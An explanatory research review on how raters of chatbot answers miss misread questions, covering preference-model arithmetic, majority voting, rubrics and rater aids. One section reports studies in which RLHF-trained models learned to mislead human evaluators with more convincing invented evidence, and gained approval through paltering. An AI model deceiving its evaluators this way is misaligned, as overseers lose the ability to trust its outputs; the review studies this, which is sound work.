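An asker who doesn't know the answer can miss a misreading as well as a factual error. A student who asks about *Howl's Moving Castle* may mean the novel and never have heard of Hayao Miyazaki, who directed the film. If the chatbot replies "Hayao Miyazaki", the student has no reason to suspect a misreading and may give the answer full marks. A film critic would recognise the name at once but might assume that the student meant the film. Detecting the mismatch requires knowing both what the student meant and who Miyazaki is.

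Askers also tend to be satisfied. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), 115 people carried out tasks with a Chinese-language assistant, rated each of its 8,060 replies, and were satisfied with 84% of them. The replies may have been good, but a dataset like this contains few complaints to learn from, and it can't reveal faults the asker didn't notice.

Outside a paid study, few users give any rating. Hong and colleagues found that users clicked "dislike" 65 times in about 40,000 conversations and rephrased their question 4,773 times. Rephrasing could be a useful sign that the assistant had misunderstood, but people also reword a question because the answer was vague or wrong.

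Recruiting askers is expensive and changes which questions get tested. Chouldechova and Mease point out that a company can't track down the person who typed a query in its logs. It has to find people who are willing to rate, ask them for queries, and replace those who drop out. The savings of up to 44% that they report are in the number of judgements and don't account for the cost of finding the askers.

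The queries people submit to a study also differ from the ones they normally type. Chouldechova and Mease warned their assessors not to submit anything very personal, because others would see it. Spelling mistakes were about half as common in the collection as in Google's logs, perhaps because people submitted the corrected version of a search instead of their first attempt. A similar collection of chatbot questions would probably leave out many about health, money and relationships. It might also contain fewer ambiguous questions, if people choose ones they expect a stranger to understand.

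Evaluators could instead have the asker state what the question meant, and have someone who knows the subject judge the answer with that statement in view. The Sheffield experiment suggests that this would reduce disagreement but not eliminate it, since outsiders with a detailed description still disagreed with the asker on about one page in five. A rater with a clear description can also still be generous. One participant marked a page as relevant to a search for the release dates of two films, then admitted on looking again that the dates weren't there. The page had seemed interesting, and the participant thought the person searching would find it useful anyway.

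## How much does a missed misreading change preference scores?

If raters often overlook a misreading, they can prefer a well-written answer to the wrong question over a plainer answer to the right one, and collecting more ratings can make the wrong result look more certain. How often this happens depends on how much better written the answer to the wrong question is, how often raters notice the misreading, and how heavily they penalise it when they do. No rating study has measured all three together, so the calculation below is only an illustration.

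### A worked example

Suppose a student asks who wrote *Howl's Moving Castle*, meaning the novel, and a rater compares two answers. The first is a polished paragraph about Hayao Miyazaki's screenplay. The second says, a little clumsily, that Diana Wynne Jones wrote the novel. Let *s* be the advantage the first answer gets from its polish, *m* the penalty if the rater notices the misreading, and *d* the detection rate.

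The Bradley–Terry model is a common basis for reward models. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Diverging Preferences*, it gives each answer a single score and sets the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B at σ(A's score − B's score). Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which Jahan and colleagues also used to predict people's choices. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a large positive difference gives close to 100%.

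Take *s* = 1 and *m* = 3. A rater who misses the misreading sees only the difference in polish and picks the Miyazaki answer with probability σ(1), or 0.73. A rater who notices it subtracts the penalty, and the probability drops to σ(1 − 3), or 0.12. A share *d* of raters notice and the rest don't, so the overall chance that the misread answer wins is

(1 − d)σ(s) + dσ(s − m)

At a detection rate of 0.25, this is 0.75 × 0.73 + 0.25 × 0.12, or about 0.58. It falls to 0.49 at a detection rate of 0.39 and to 0.19 at 0.88. The three detection rates come from Rogers and Norton's debate experiments and stand in for the rates among raters of AI answers, which nobody knows.

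Each answer wins half the time when *d*, the share of raters who notice the misreading, equals (σ(s) − 0.5)/(σ(s) − σ(s − m)), which is about 0.38 here. If fewer than 38% of raters notice, the wrong answer wins more often than it loses.

That threshold depends heavily on the polish advantage, rising to 62% if *s* is 2 and falling to 22% if *s* is 0.5. The debate results suggest a value near the lower end, because the halting speaker was rated only about half a point below the fluent one, and the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating of the fluent version would beat a random rating of the halting version about 63% of the time, which corresponds to an *s* of roughly 0.5. Raters may react more strongly to polish when they see two answers side by side, and polish in writing can include much more than fluency, such as assertiveness,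 which also tends to raise scores.

Even if every rater who noticed the misreading rejected the answer outright, the threshold would only fall from 38% to 32%, because the raters who miss it still prefer the polished answer. A mild penalty has a larger effect. If *m* is no larger than *s*, the misread answer is still at least as likely to win, even when every rater notices the misreading.

The penalty of 3 may be far too high for near matches, because debate listeners did not penalise them even when they remembered the question. If raters behave the same way, *m* is close to zero and the polished answer wins about 73% of the time at any detection rate. Better detection would then barely change preference scores unless raters also had a reason to count the misreading against the answer.

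### Why more raters may not help

Developers commonly collect several ratings of each pair and train on the majority's choice. The usual justification is Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. *Jury Theorems* explains that if voters err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

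In the example with a detection rate of 0.25, each rater picks the misread answer with probability 0.58. The chance that a majority of nine independent raters pick it is about 69%. With 101 raters, it would be about 94%.

Raters may also all miss the same misreading, for example if they all think of the film first. The table compares nine raters who notice misreadings independently with nine who, on each question, either all notice or all miss the misreading. It uses the same values of *s* and *m*, and adds the 69% detection rate among debate listeners who were told to check whether the speakers answered the question.

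| Detection rate | Misread answer wins with one rater | With a majority of nine who notice independently | With a majority of nine who all notice or all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 58% | 69% | 70% |
| 0.39 | 49% | 48% | 57% |
| 0.69 | 31% | 11% | 29% |
| 0.88 | 19% | 2% | 11% |

When detection is good, nine independent raters correct nearly all of each other's mistakes. But nine raters who all miss the same misreadings still choose the misread answer 11% of the time at a detection rate of 0.88. Adding more such raters would raise this slightly, towards 12%, the share of questions on which they all miss the misreading.

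When raters miss the same misreadings, their wrong verdicts also look more convincing. At a detection rate of 0.25, at least seven of the nine raters vote for the misread answer in 19% of cases if they notice the misreading independently, and in 41% if they all notice it or all miss it. An evaluator who treated a lopsided vote as a sign of a reliable label would trust many wrong labels.

Real raters probably fall somewhere between these extremes, as the overlapping errors of the outsiders in the Sheffield search experiment suggest.

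AI judges show the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ is equivalent to roughly k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that comes to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges of the same quality would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time.

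Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the most common answer among 100 people. That is reasonable for this task, but if most people misread a question the same way, their answer would count as right.

A related mistake is to treat every vote as separate evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 answer pairs, with votes from ten AI judges on each pair. Counting all the votes as independent produced a statistically significant preference in 79% of the sets, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

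Disagreement can be more informative than agreement, because a rater who dissents may have thought of another reading. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied two preference datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In about a fifth of the disagreements the researchers sampled, the two answers interpreted an underspecified request in different, valid ways. This implies that raters split over such requests in roughly 5% to 8% of all pairs.

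A majority vote discards this information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on majority labels, and those models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed. Training on every individual label did not solve the problem either. The 5% to 8% also leaves out any pair whose raters all missed the same alternative reading, since those raters had no reason to disagree.

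### Pairs that share a misreading

A comparison between two answers can penalise a misreading only if one of them avoids it. Suppose both answers to the student discuss the film, and the rater knows that the student meant the novel. If the answers score *s₁* and *s₂* for polish and each loses *m* for the misreading, the chance that the first one wins is σ((s₁ − m) − (s₂ − m)), which equals σ(s₁ − s₂). The penalty cancels out, however large it is and however good the rater. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, makes the general point that only the difference between two rewards matters in this model.

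The rater's choice can still show which account of the film is clearer or more accurate. But a reward model trained on that choice doesn't learn whether the film was the right subject, and it may learn to favour a better-written answer to the wrong question.

Scoring answers separately can preserve information that a comparison loses. In HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined, people scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, so a rater could have given both film answers a 1. A reward model that predicts those scores can learn to give both answers low scores. If developers keep only the difference between the scores, the pair looks like any other tie.

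Pairs of answers that share a reading may be common, because developers often draw both answers from the same model. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) found that answers sampled independently from a small Qwen model consistently followed the same interpretation of an ambiguous request.

Even explicit instructions to look for other readings may not be enough to find them all. In *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025), Saparina and Lapata asked a small Llama model to list every meaning of ambiguous database requests, such as one for each hotel's "rating", which could mean its stars or its guest reviews. Another model then turned those meanings into database queries. The queries covered at least one valid reading for about 82% of the requests in each of two datasets, but covered all the readings for only 26% in one dataset and 17% in the other.

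Drawing the two answers from different models may not help much. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested models on 120 reasoning problems that involved negation but did not specify how to interpret the negation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer in every group of problems, though open models varied more. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) included a set of logic problems with several valid solutions, and pairs of models favoured the same solution on between 63% and 81% of them. The second paper measured which solution models chose, not which reading, but both results suggest that using a model from another developer does not guarantee a different reading.

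One remedy is to make the answers differ on purpose. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) for values such as tradition and self-expression. When they sampled four answers from a model in the ordinary way, at least one reflected traditional values in 15% of cases, on average across 21 models. When they told a model to write four answers representing diverse values, that rose to 60%, and reward-based and other training methods became better at learning people's preferences. Developers could request one answer about the novel and one about the film. The rater could then choose between readings, but one who doesn't know what the student meant would still have to guess.

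### What training on flawed ratings does

If a model earns rewards for answers that raters wrongly accept, training could make its mistakes harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on raters' judgements. The experiment covered wrong answers in general, not misreadings in particular, and used small models that are now far out of date.

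In the reading task, a version of Meta's Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could run it. Each group judged outputs for 250 problems, some produced before training and some after, without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct decisions.

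The researchers trained the reading model with two different reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and one that learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The last two columns of the table cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in outputs that people approved | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
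|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. In the reading task, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often, and people found its invented evidence more convincing.

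A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how typical this result is. They examined the code and found that training had cut most of the reading passages so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, they no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage at all, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it.

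When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena rewards, full passages and a newer Llama model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed close to 50%, the level of guessing. They re-ran only one of the three training setups. They also did not repeat the human evaluations, so they did not test whether people would have found the corrected model's remaining mistakes more convincing.

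*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that shortened inputs are common outside the largest AI companies, and that withholding the passage simulates the situation of people who lack time to check a long source. But the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented its setup as standard practice. The experiment is best read as evidence of what can happen when the reward model lacks the information it needs.

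That condition is much less artificial for a misread question. If the student never mentioned the novel, neither the rater nor the reward model can recover the missing fact by reading more carefully. Chandna and colleagues also ran their newer model with the passages cut and withheld as before, and accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. By analogy, training on ratings that don't account for the intended reading may not make a model better at finding it, but won't necessarily make it worse.

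Later work supports the wider concern that answers can win approval without being honest. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but it also increased misleading language, including paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. An answer to a misread question can also leave the asker with a false impression, even if it results from a wrong guess about what they meant.

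Developers' usual checks might not reveal the damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted a growing share of the labels used to train reward models. The reward signal halved only after between a sixth and a third of the labels were corrupt, but the results of the standard test, which measures how often the reward model picks the preferred answer of a pair, barely changed. Missed misreadings would affect a much narrower set of questions, so their effect on overall accuracy could be even harder to see.

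## Which instructions and rubrics make raters check the reading?

Google has its search raters mark down a result that fits an unlikely reading of the query, however good the page is. Other evaluators tell raters what the asker wanted, have them score against a list of readings, or make them justify each judgement. No study has measured whether any of these methods helps raters of AI answers catch misreadings. The most promising methods show raters the readings, in a note, a list or a rubric, because a rater who has thought of only one reading can check an answer carefully and still miss a misreading. Even raters who notice a misreading may not lower the score unless the instructions specify how much to deduct.

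### A lower score for unlikely readings

Under Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), people who rate its search results first work out what a query could mean and how many users would intend each meaning, and then rate the result. Most users intend a *dominant* reading, and many or some intend a *common* one. Fewer intend a *minor* reading, which can be reasonable or unlikely, and almost nobody intends a "no chance" reading. The September 2025 version of the guidelines was still current in April 2026, according to TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026).

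| Rating | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Fully Meets | The one specific result that almost everyone who types the query wants |
| Highly Meets | A very helpful result for a dominant, common or reasonable minor reading |
| Moderately Meets | A helpful result for one of those readings |
| Slightly Meets | A less helpful result for one of those readings, or a helpful result for an unlikely one |
| Fails to Meet | A result that helps almost nobody, such as one for a "no chance" reading |

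For the query "hot dog" typed in the United States, a very helpful page about the nutritional value of hot dogs could earn Highly Meets. A page about an obscure 1984 film called *Hot Dog* gets only Slightly Meets, even though Google considers its content good, because few people who type the query want the film. A page about an overheated pet gets Fails to Meet.

The rule therefore caps the score of a page that answers an unlikely reading of the query. Google is stricter when the query rules a reading out. A forecast for Paris, France, gets the lowest rating if the user typed "weather paris, texas". By the same logic, a report about bleeding in the lungs would fail if the question mentioned a tonsillectomy.

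Google also tries to stop raters from inferring a query's meaning from the search results. Raters should look up a query they don't understand but shouldn't rely on the top results, which may leave out some of its meanings. If they still don't understand it, they hand the task back.

The scale measures how well a result suits plausible users, not whether it suits the person who asked. For a user in California who types "batman", a page about the Turkish city of Batman gets Fails to Meet, although someone planning a trip there would want it. A page can also rate well without helping the person who asked. Many people who type "Who wrote Howl's Moving Castle?" could mean the film, so a very helpful page about Hayao Miyazaki's screenplay could get Highly Meets, even though the student who asks about the novel can't use it. It could not get Fully Meets, which requires a query with one clear meaning.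 Rating results this way is reasonable for a search engine, which can list a page about the novel just below, but a chatbot that gives a single answer has no second result to offer.

The guidelines contain no figures on how consistently raters sort readings into these classes. Raters may not be very consistent, since two raters in the 2020 question-answering competition agreed only 61% of the time on whether a question was ambiguous. Google expanded its advice on minor readings in January 2025 (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages*, 2025), but longer instructions have drawbacks. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues counted the phrase "use your judgment" 22 times in that year's version of the guidelines. When they gave their own crowdworkers detailed definitions and examples, the workers complained about the amount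 of reading and felt less sure where a page belonged. Each new clarification exposed more borderline cases, so the researchers settled on very short instructions.

### Telling raters what the asker wanted

Raters who know what the asker wanted don't have to estimate how many people would share a reading. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this on questions from five collections used to evaluate language models. For each question, AI models wrote up to ten follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up might ask whether the user has hypertension. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each follow-up so that the answers together described one consistent user. People who checked the material for 154 of the questions considered about 76% of the follow-ups important.

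Online raters then compared answers from three pairs of models, on 100 questions per pair, under three conditions. In the first, raters saw only the question and the two answers. In the other two, they also saw the context and had to mark whether each answer met each requirement in it before choosing the better answer. The models had written their answers without the context in one of these two conditions and with it in the other. Three people judged every comparison, giving 2,700 ratings, and a group of AI judges rated answers under the same conditions.

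Giving the context only to the raters comes closest to testing for misreadings, because the raters then know what the user wants, while the model has to answer without that information. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won; the rest were ties.

| Models compared | Judges | No context | Context for raters only | Context for models and raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40 – 49 | 41 – 51 | 53 – 33 |
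| | AI | 39 – 53 | 54 – 46 | 68 – 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59 – 38 | 46 – 36 | 56 – 24 |
| | AI | 47 – 47 | 45 – 55 | 75 – 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39 – 54 | 37 – 50 | 49 – 34 |
| | AI | 55 – 39 | 47 – 53 | 64 – 36 |

Malaviya and colleagues emphasise that context can reverse the ranking of two models. With human raters, this happened only when the models also had the context, a setup that mainly tests how well models follow instructions. When only the raters had the context, the winner changed in none of the three pairs for human raters and in all three for AI judges, though one of those pairs had been almost tied.

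Agreement, measured as the share of ratings that matched the majority's choice, followed a similar pattern. When only the raters had context, agreement among people rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, but none of the three increases was statistically significant. Among AI judges, it rose by 8 to 11 points.

Raters with context also cited style, length or tone 5 to 7 percentage points less often when justifying their choices, and cited content more often. Part of this shift comes from how the researchers sorted the reasons, because "content" included whether an answer fitted the context, which raters without context could not mention. The raters with context had also just worked through a checklist, which may have caused the shift instead of the context.

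Context might help more with misreadings than these results suggest. GPT-4o labelled only 1.9% of the questions in the original sample as ambiguous, and much of the context was about things like the user's expertise or how much detail they wanted. Two models that don't know the context may also make the same assumptions, which gives a rater no reason to prefer either answer. Ties between Claude and Llama rose from 4% to 18% when only the raters had context. If one answer names Diana Wynne Jones and the other Hayao Miyazaki, a note that the student means the novel should help a rater choose between them much more than a note that the student is a beginner.

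The researchers allowed seven minutes and paid $1.75 for each comparison, but finding out what the asker wanted is harder than providing time and pay. Malaviya and colleagues invented their users, which works for a benchmark because its designers can decide what a question means before any model answers it. Inventing users can't show what a real person meant by a question in a chat log.

### Scoring against a list of readings

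If nobody knows which reading the asker intended, evaluators can list the likely ones. Stelmakh and colleagues did this for their dataset of ambiguous questions. Their evaluators were given each reading as an unambiguous question and checked whether the answer contained enough information to answer that question correctly.

The list for the student's question would contain "Who wrote the novel *Howl's Moving Castle*?" and "Who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*?" The reply "Hayao Miyazaki wrote *Howl's Moving Castle*" is right for the film and wrong for the novel, so it must be about the film. A rater who had never heard of the novel could work this out from the list and its answers.

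The score is the share of readings that an answer covers, so the Miyazaki reply gets one half. A reply that names only Diana Wynne Jones also gets one half. The list brings the misreading to light but doesn't penalise it, because it treats both readings as equally good. Evaluators who know the intended reading can mark it on the list. Otherwise, they could weight each reading by the share of askers who probably mean it and score the answer as

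w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

where *w* is a reading's weight and *c* is 1 if the answer covers it and 0 if not. If 70% of askers meant the film, the Miyazaki reply would score 0.7, the Jones reply 0.3, and an answer that covered both would score 1. Google's classes are a rough version of such weights.

Stelmakh and colleagues also compared this count with overall impressions on 45 questions, judging the answers themselves without knowing who or what had written each one. Passages retrieved from Wikipedia covered 36% of the readings. Summaries that a small language model wrote from those passages covered 26%, but earned slightly more of the available points for overall impression, 41% against 38%. The researchers attributed the higher score to the summaries' length, about 60 words on average against 200 for the passages. The difference in overall impression is too small to mean much on 45 questions,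 but an overall score clearly can't replace a count of readings.

The same comparison shows how hard it is to think of the readings without help. Human writers who had the list covered 94% of the readings, while those who had to find them themselves covered 53%. Part of the gap may come from training, which only the writers with the list received. Raters who have no list, and less time than a writer, could easily overlook just as many readings.

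Someone has to compile the list of readings, and it may be wrong. The writers questioned the listed readings for 474 of 6,790 questions, or 7%, though in some cases the writers may have misunderstood. Long lists are also impractical. Stelmakh and colleagues had already left out 417 questions with more than six readings, including one with 46. The questions they kept have 3.4 different short answers on average, according to *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (2023), so a rater would have to make three or four checks per answer.

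### Writing down the reading or a reason

Without a list of possible readings, raters could still write down what they think a question means before they see the answer, so that the answer can't suggest a reading to them. Law and colleagues had participants do this with search queries, and some changed their minds once they saw the results. The study did not test whether this step made the final judgements more accurate. The step also doesn't help raters find readings they haven't thought of, since they will write down only the ones that occur to them.

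McDonnell and colleagues provide better evidence for a related step, in which raters have to support each judgement. They paid crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge how relevant web pages were to search topics, on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In one version of the task, workers only chose a rating, while in another they also had to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. The researchers compared the ratings with those of official TREC assessors.

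Workers who had to copy an excerpt gave more accurate ratings, even when the researchers ignored the excerpts. Workers who had completed at least 20 of these tasks averaged 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without it. Copying excerpts may slow other raters more. In an earlier study, two trained annotators typically took twice as long when they had to mark the evidence for their labels.

In a third version, a second worker saw the first one's rating and excerpt and could correct the rating. This improved accuracy further with the same number of workers and at the same cost. Accurate workers tended to copy overlapping passages, so the researchers could also improve the combined ratings by discarding ratings whose excerpts overlapped little with the others.

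McDonnell and colleagues suggest that requiring an excerpt encourages careful thought and deters cheating, because inventing a plausible excerpt takes about as much effort as doing the task. It should help when the sign of a misreading is in the third paragraph of a long answer, or when the answer contradicts a detail in the question. But carelessness is only one reason raters miss misreadings, and an excerpt does little for a rater who has also misread the question and can copy "Hayao Miyazaki wrote *Howl's Moving Castle*" as evidence that the answer is relevant.

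Someone who knows the student meant the novel could still spot the error later by reading the excerpt. McDonnell and colleagues had wanted this kind of record. In their pilot study, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and with one of the researchers, but not with the official assessors. The researchers never found out why, because the assessors had left no reasons.

### A separate question about the reading

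Evaluators can also ask raters whether the answer addresses the intended reading, and record the reply separately from the overall score. In the staged debates, telling listeners to check for relevance greatly increased the share who could name the question.

The wording of a rubric item matters when the question is ambiguous. A rater who thinks only of the film will say yes to "Does this answer the question?" The rater is more likely to notice the other reading if asked "Is this answer about the novel, the film, both or neither?", because the options mention it. The item may also need to be prominent, since the academics in Portugal missed several wrong assumptions even though their 20-question form included similar items.

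A separate item isn't enough if the final score hides its result. Suppose raters score two answers to the student from 1 to 5 on five items, and the evaluator averages each answer's scores.

| Answer | Intended reading | Accuracy | Completeness | Organisation | Clarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished paragraph about the film | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Plain answer about the novel | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.8 |

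The paragraph about the film wins even though the rater caught the misreading and gave it the lowest possible mark. If a misread answer can't score more than 2 overall, the plain answer wins by 3.8 to 2. Letting raters combine the items themselves is risky because some may give the reading little weight, as some experts did with relevance when comparing research reports.

Scoring criteria separately does not necessarily make raters agree more. In one dataset from *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), all three raters gave the same overall score in 26% of cases. With separate criteria, all three agreed in only 13%, although two of the three agreed in all the other cases.

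High agreement could be just as misleading. In *MARCH* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous questions that take several steps to answer, raters said "yes" to one criterion for nearly every answer. Their raw agreement was very high, but their kappa was low because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when raters nearly always say "yes". If most answers take the intended reading, an item about misreadings could produce the same pattern, and raters who always ticked "yes" would agree perfectly while missing every misreading.

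### Rubrics for a single question

A *rubric* is a written set of criteria for scoring an answer. Jahan and colleagues applied the same nine criteria to every question, so none could mention a novel or a film. Evaluators can instead write a new rubric for each question that includes the intended reading.

*ExecRubrics* (2026) describes such a rubric as a list of pairs, (r₁, p₁) to (rₙ, pₙ). Each *r* is a criterion in words and each *p* is a number of points, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the points for those it meets can then be added up. A rubric for the student might look like this:

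| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Names Diana Wynne Jones as the author of the novel | +5 |
| Names Hayao Miyazaki as the only writer | −5 |
| Explains that the film had a different writer | +1 |
| Is clear and well organised | +1 |

The polished paragraph about Miyazaki scores −4, while a clumsy sentence about Jones scores 5. Whoever wrote the rubric has already noticed that the question has two readings and worked out which one the student meant, so the rater doesn't have to.

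Developers of benchmarks for long research reports have adopted this approach. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) uses one of these benchmarks, DRACO, whose criteria for each task cover factual accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation, and citations. Some criteria add points and others subtract them.

The best evidence that such rubrics can expose a misreading comes from an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who removed details from research questions and scored the resulting reports against criteria for the complete questions. Scores fell by nearly half on one benchmark, although reports could also lose points for being vague. A rubric that covered only citations would not have detected the problem.

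Writing a rubric for every question takes a lot of work, and each rubric works for only one question. A more serious risk is that the rubric's writer misreads the question. If the writer thinks only of the film, the rubric will give 5 points to an answer that names Miyazaki and none to one that names only Jones. Raters who notice the other reading would have to depart from the rubric to give the right score. Raters would probably still agree with each other, since they are all following the same criteria. According to *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, a rubric "cannot fix inherently ambiguous data", although it is the main tool for reducing disagreement.

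The usual test of a rubric may not catch raters' misreadings, because it measures agreement with their preferences. *ExecRubrics* defines a rubric's accuracy as the share of answer pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Suppose that in ten of 100 pairs, raters preferred an answer that misread the question. Rubrics based on the intended readings would disagree with the raters on those ten pairs and could be at most 90% accurate, while rubrics that shared the raters' misreadings could reach 100%.

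The simplest safeguard would be to have the asker approve the rubric. If the asker isn't available, two people could write the criteria independently and compare them. They would still miss a reading neither had thought of, but a difference between their rubrics would show that the question needs rereading.

### A sample protocol

Evaluators could combine several of these methods. The table applies them to the student's question and the answer "Hayao Miyazaki wrote *Howl's Moving Castle*". Nobody has tested the whole combination, but the last column shows how much evidence supports each part.

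| Step | For this question | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The asker states the intended reading | "I mean the novel, for an essay" | Partly. Malaviya and colleagues gave raters invented context, mostly for questions that weren't ambiguous |
| 2. The evaluator lists the likely readings, with their answers, and marks the intended one | Novel, by Diana Wynne Jones (intended); film, by Hayao Miyazaki | Partly. Stelmakh and colleagues found that writers with a list covered far more readings, but did not compare raters with and without one |
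| 3. The rater copies the words that answer the question | "Hayao Miyazaki wrote *Howl's Moving Castle*" | Yes, for web pages, by McDonnell and colleagues |
| 4. The rater chooses the reading that those words fit | Film | No |
| 5. A second rater checks steps 3 and 4 | Agrees that it is the film | Partly. McDonnell and colleagues had a second worker check relevance ratings, not readings |
| 6. The rater scores the answer from 1 to 5, with a maximum of 2 for an unstated wrong reading | 2 at most | No. Google uses a similar cap but gives no test of it |

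An answer that explains that Jones wrote the novel and Miyazaki wrote the film could still score 5, because it covers the intended reading and distinguishes the two. The exact limit of 2 is arbitrary, but it has to be low enough that good writing can't make up for the wrong reading. A developer might allow a 3 for an answer that states its guess by beginning "If you mean the film".

The rater should score each answer separately before comparing it with another, so that two answers about the film both get low scores.

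If the asker can't be reached, the evaluator has no intended reading to mark. The evaluator could then weight the readings by how common they probably are, but the score would measure how well an answer serves the typical asker rather than whether it misread this asker's question.

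## Which kinds of help show a rater the reading an answer took?

Even a rater who knows that the student means the novel has to work out what the answer is about. Software can help show this, for example by linking the answer to its source, stating the reading beside it, or adding a critique from another model. Raters caught slightly more wrong answers when given links and many more planted flaws when given critiques, but the experiments did not measure misreadings separately. Stating the reading is probably the most direct aid, though the main study of that method tested whether the statements were accurate, not whether they helped raters.

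Suppose a chatbot tells the student, "Hayao Miyazaki wrote *Howl's Moving Castle*." The table shows what each aid could add.

| Aid | What the rater might see |
|---|---|
| Link to the source | The title in the question, joined to the title in a sentence about a 2004 animated film |
| Stated reading | "Taking the title to mean the film: Hayao Miyazaki" |
| Reconstructed question | "Who wrote *Howl's Moving Castle*?" |
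| Rival answers | "Novel: Diana Wynne Jones" next to "Film: Hayao Miyazaki" |
| Critique | "The question could be about the novel, which has a different author" |
| Cross-examination | The chatbot's reply to "Which work does your answer refer to?" |

### Linking the answer to its source

Lamm and colleagues designed explanations that connect a question to the passage containing its answer. An annotator picks the sentence that supplies the answer, then matches each phrase in the question with the phrase in that sentence that means the same thing. Replacing the matched phrases with X leaves a pattern that a reader can check. For "Who wrote the film Howl's Moving Castle?", the sentence becomes "X is a 2004 Japanese animated fantasy film written and directed by ANSWER", which implies "ANSWER wrote X".

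A wrong answer can break this chain in two places. The matched phrases may refer to different things, as when a link equates the White House with a state capitol building. Or the phrases may match while the sentence states a different fact, such as the number of people over 65 when the question asks about people over 50. Most misreadings resemble the White House error, because the answer is about something other than what the asker meant.

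To test whether the links help, Lamm and colleagues recruited 354 untrained raters and prepared 100 questions, half of them with wrong answers. For each question, raters saw a passage and a highlighted answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Of the raters, 121 had no further help, 117 also saw the key sentence highlighted, and 116 saw both the key sentence and the matched phrases. The raters knew that about half of the answers were wrong and were told not to look anything up. Each judged 41 questions on average.

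The researchers chose difficult cases. They used wrong answers that a question-answering system had given confidently even though the passage contained no answer, and right answers that the system had been unsure about.

| Help | Wrong answers caught | Caught when the phrases referred to different things | Caught when the fact was different | Right answers accepted | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
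| None | 44.3% | 44.7% | 43.9% | 90.4% | 73.1% |
| Key sentence | 47.1% | 48.0% | 46.1% | 92.4% | 72.6% |
| Key sentence and matched phrases | 49.7% | 51.0% | 48.2% | 90.6% | 70.5% |

Raters accepted between 70% and 73% of the answers, even though they knew that only about half were right. With the full explanation, they still accepted half of the wrong ones. The explanation raised detection by 5.4 percentage points, and highlighting the sentence alone raised it by about half as much. The difference between the two aids is small enough that the matched phrases may have added little.

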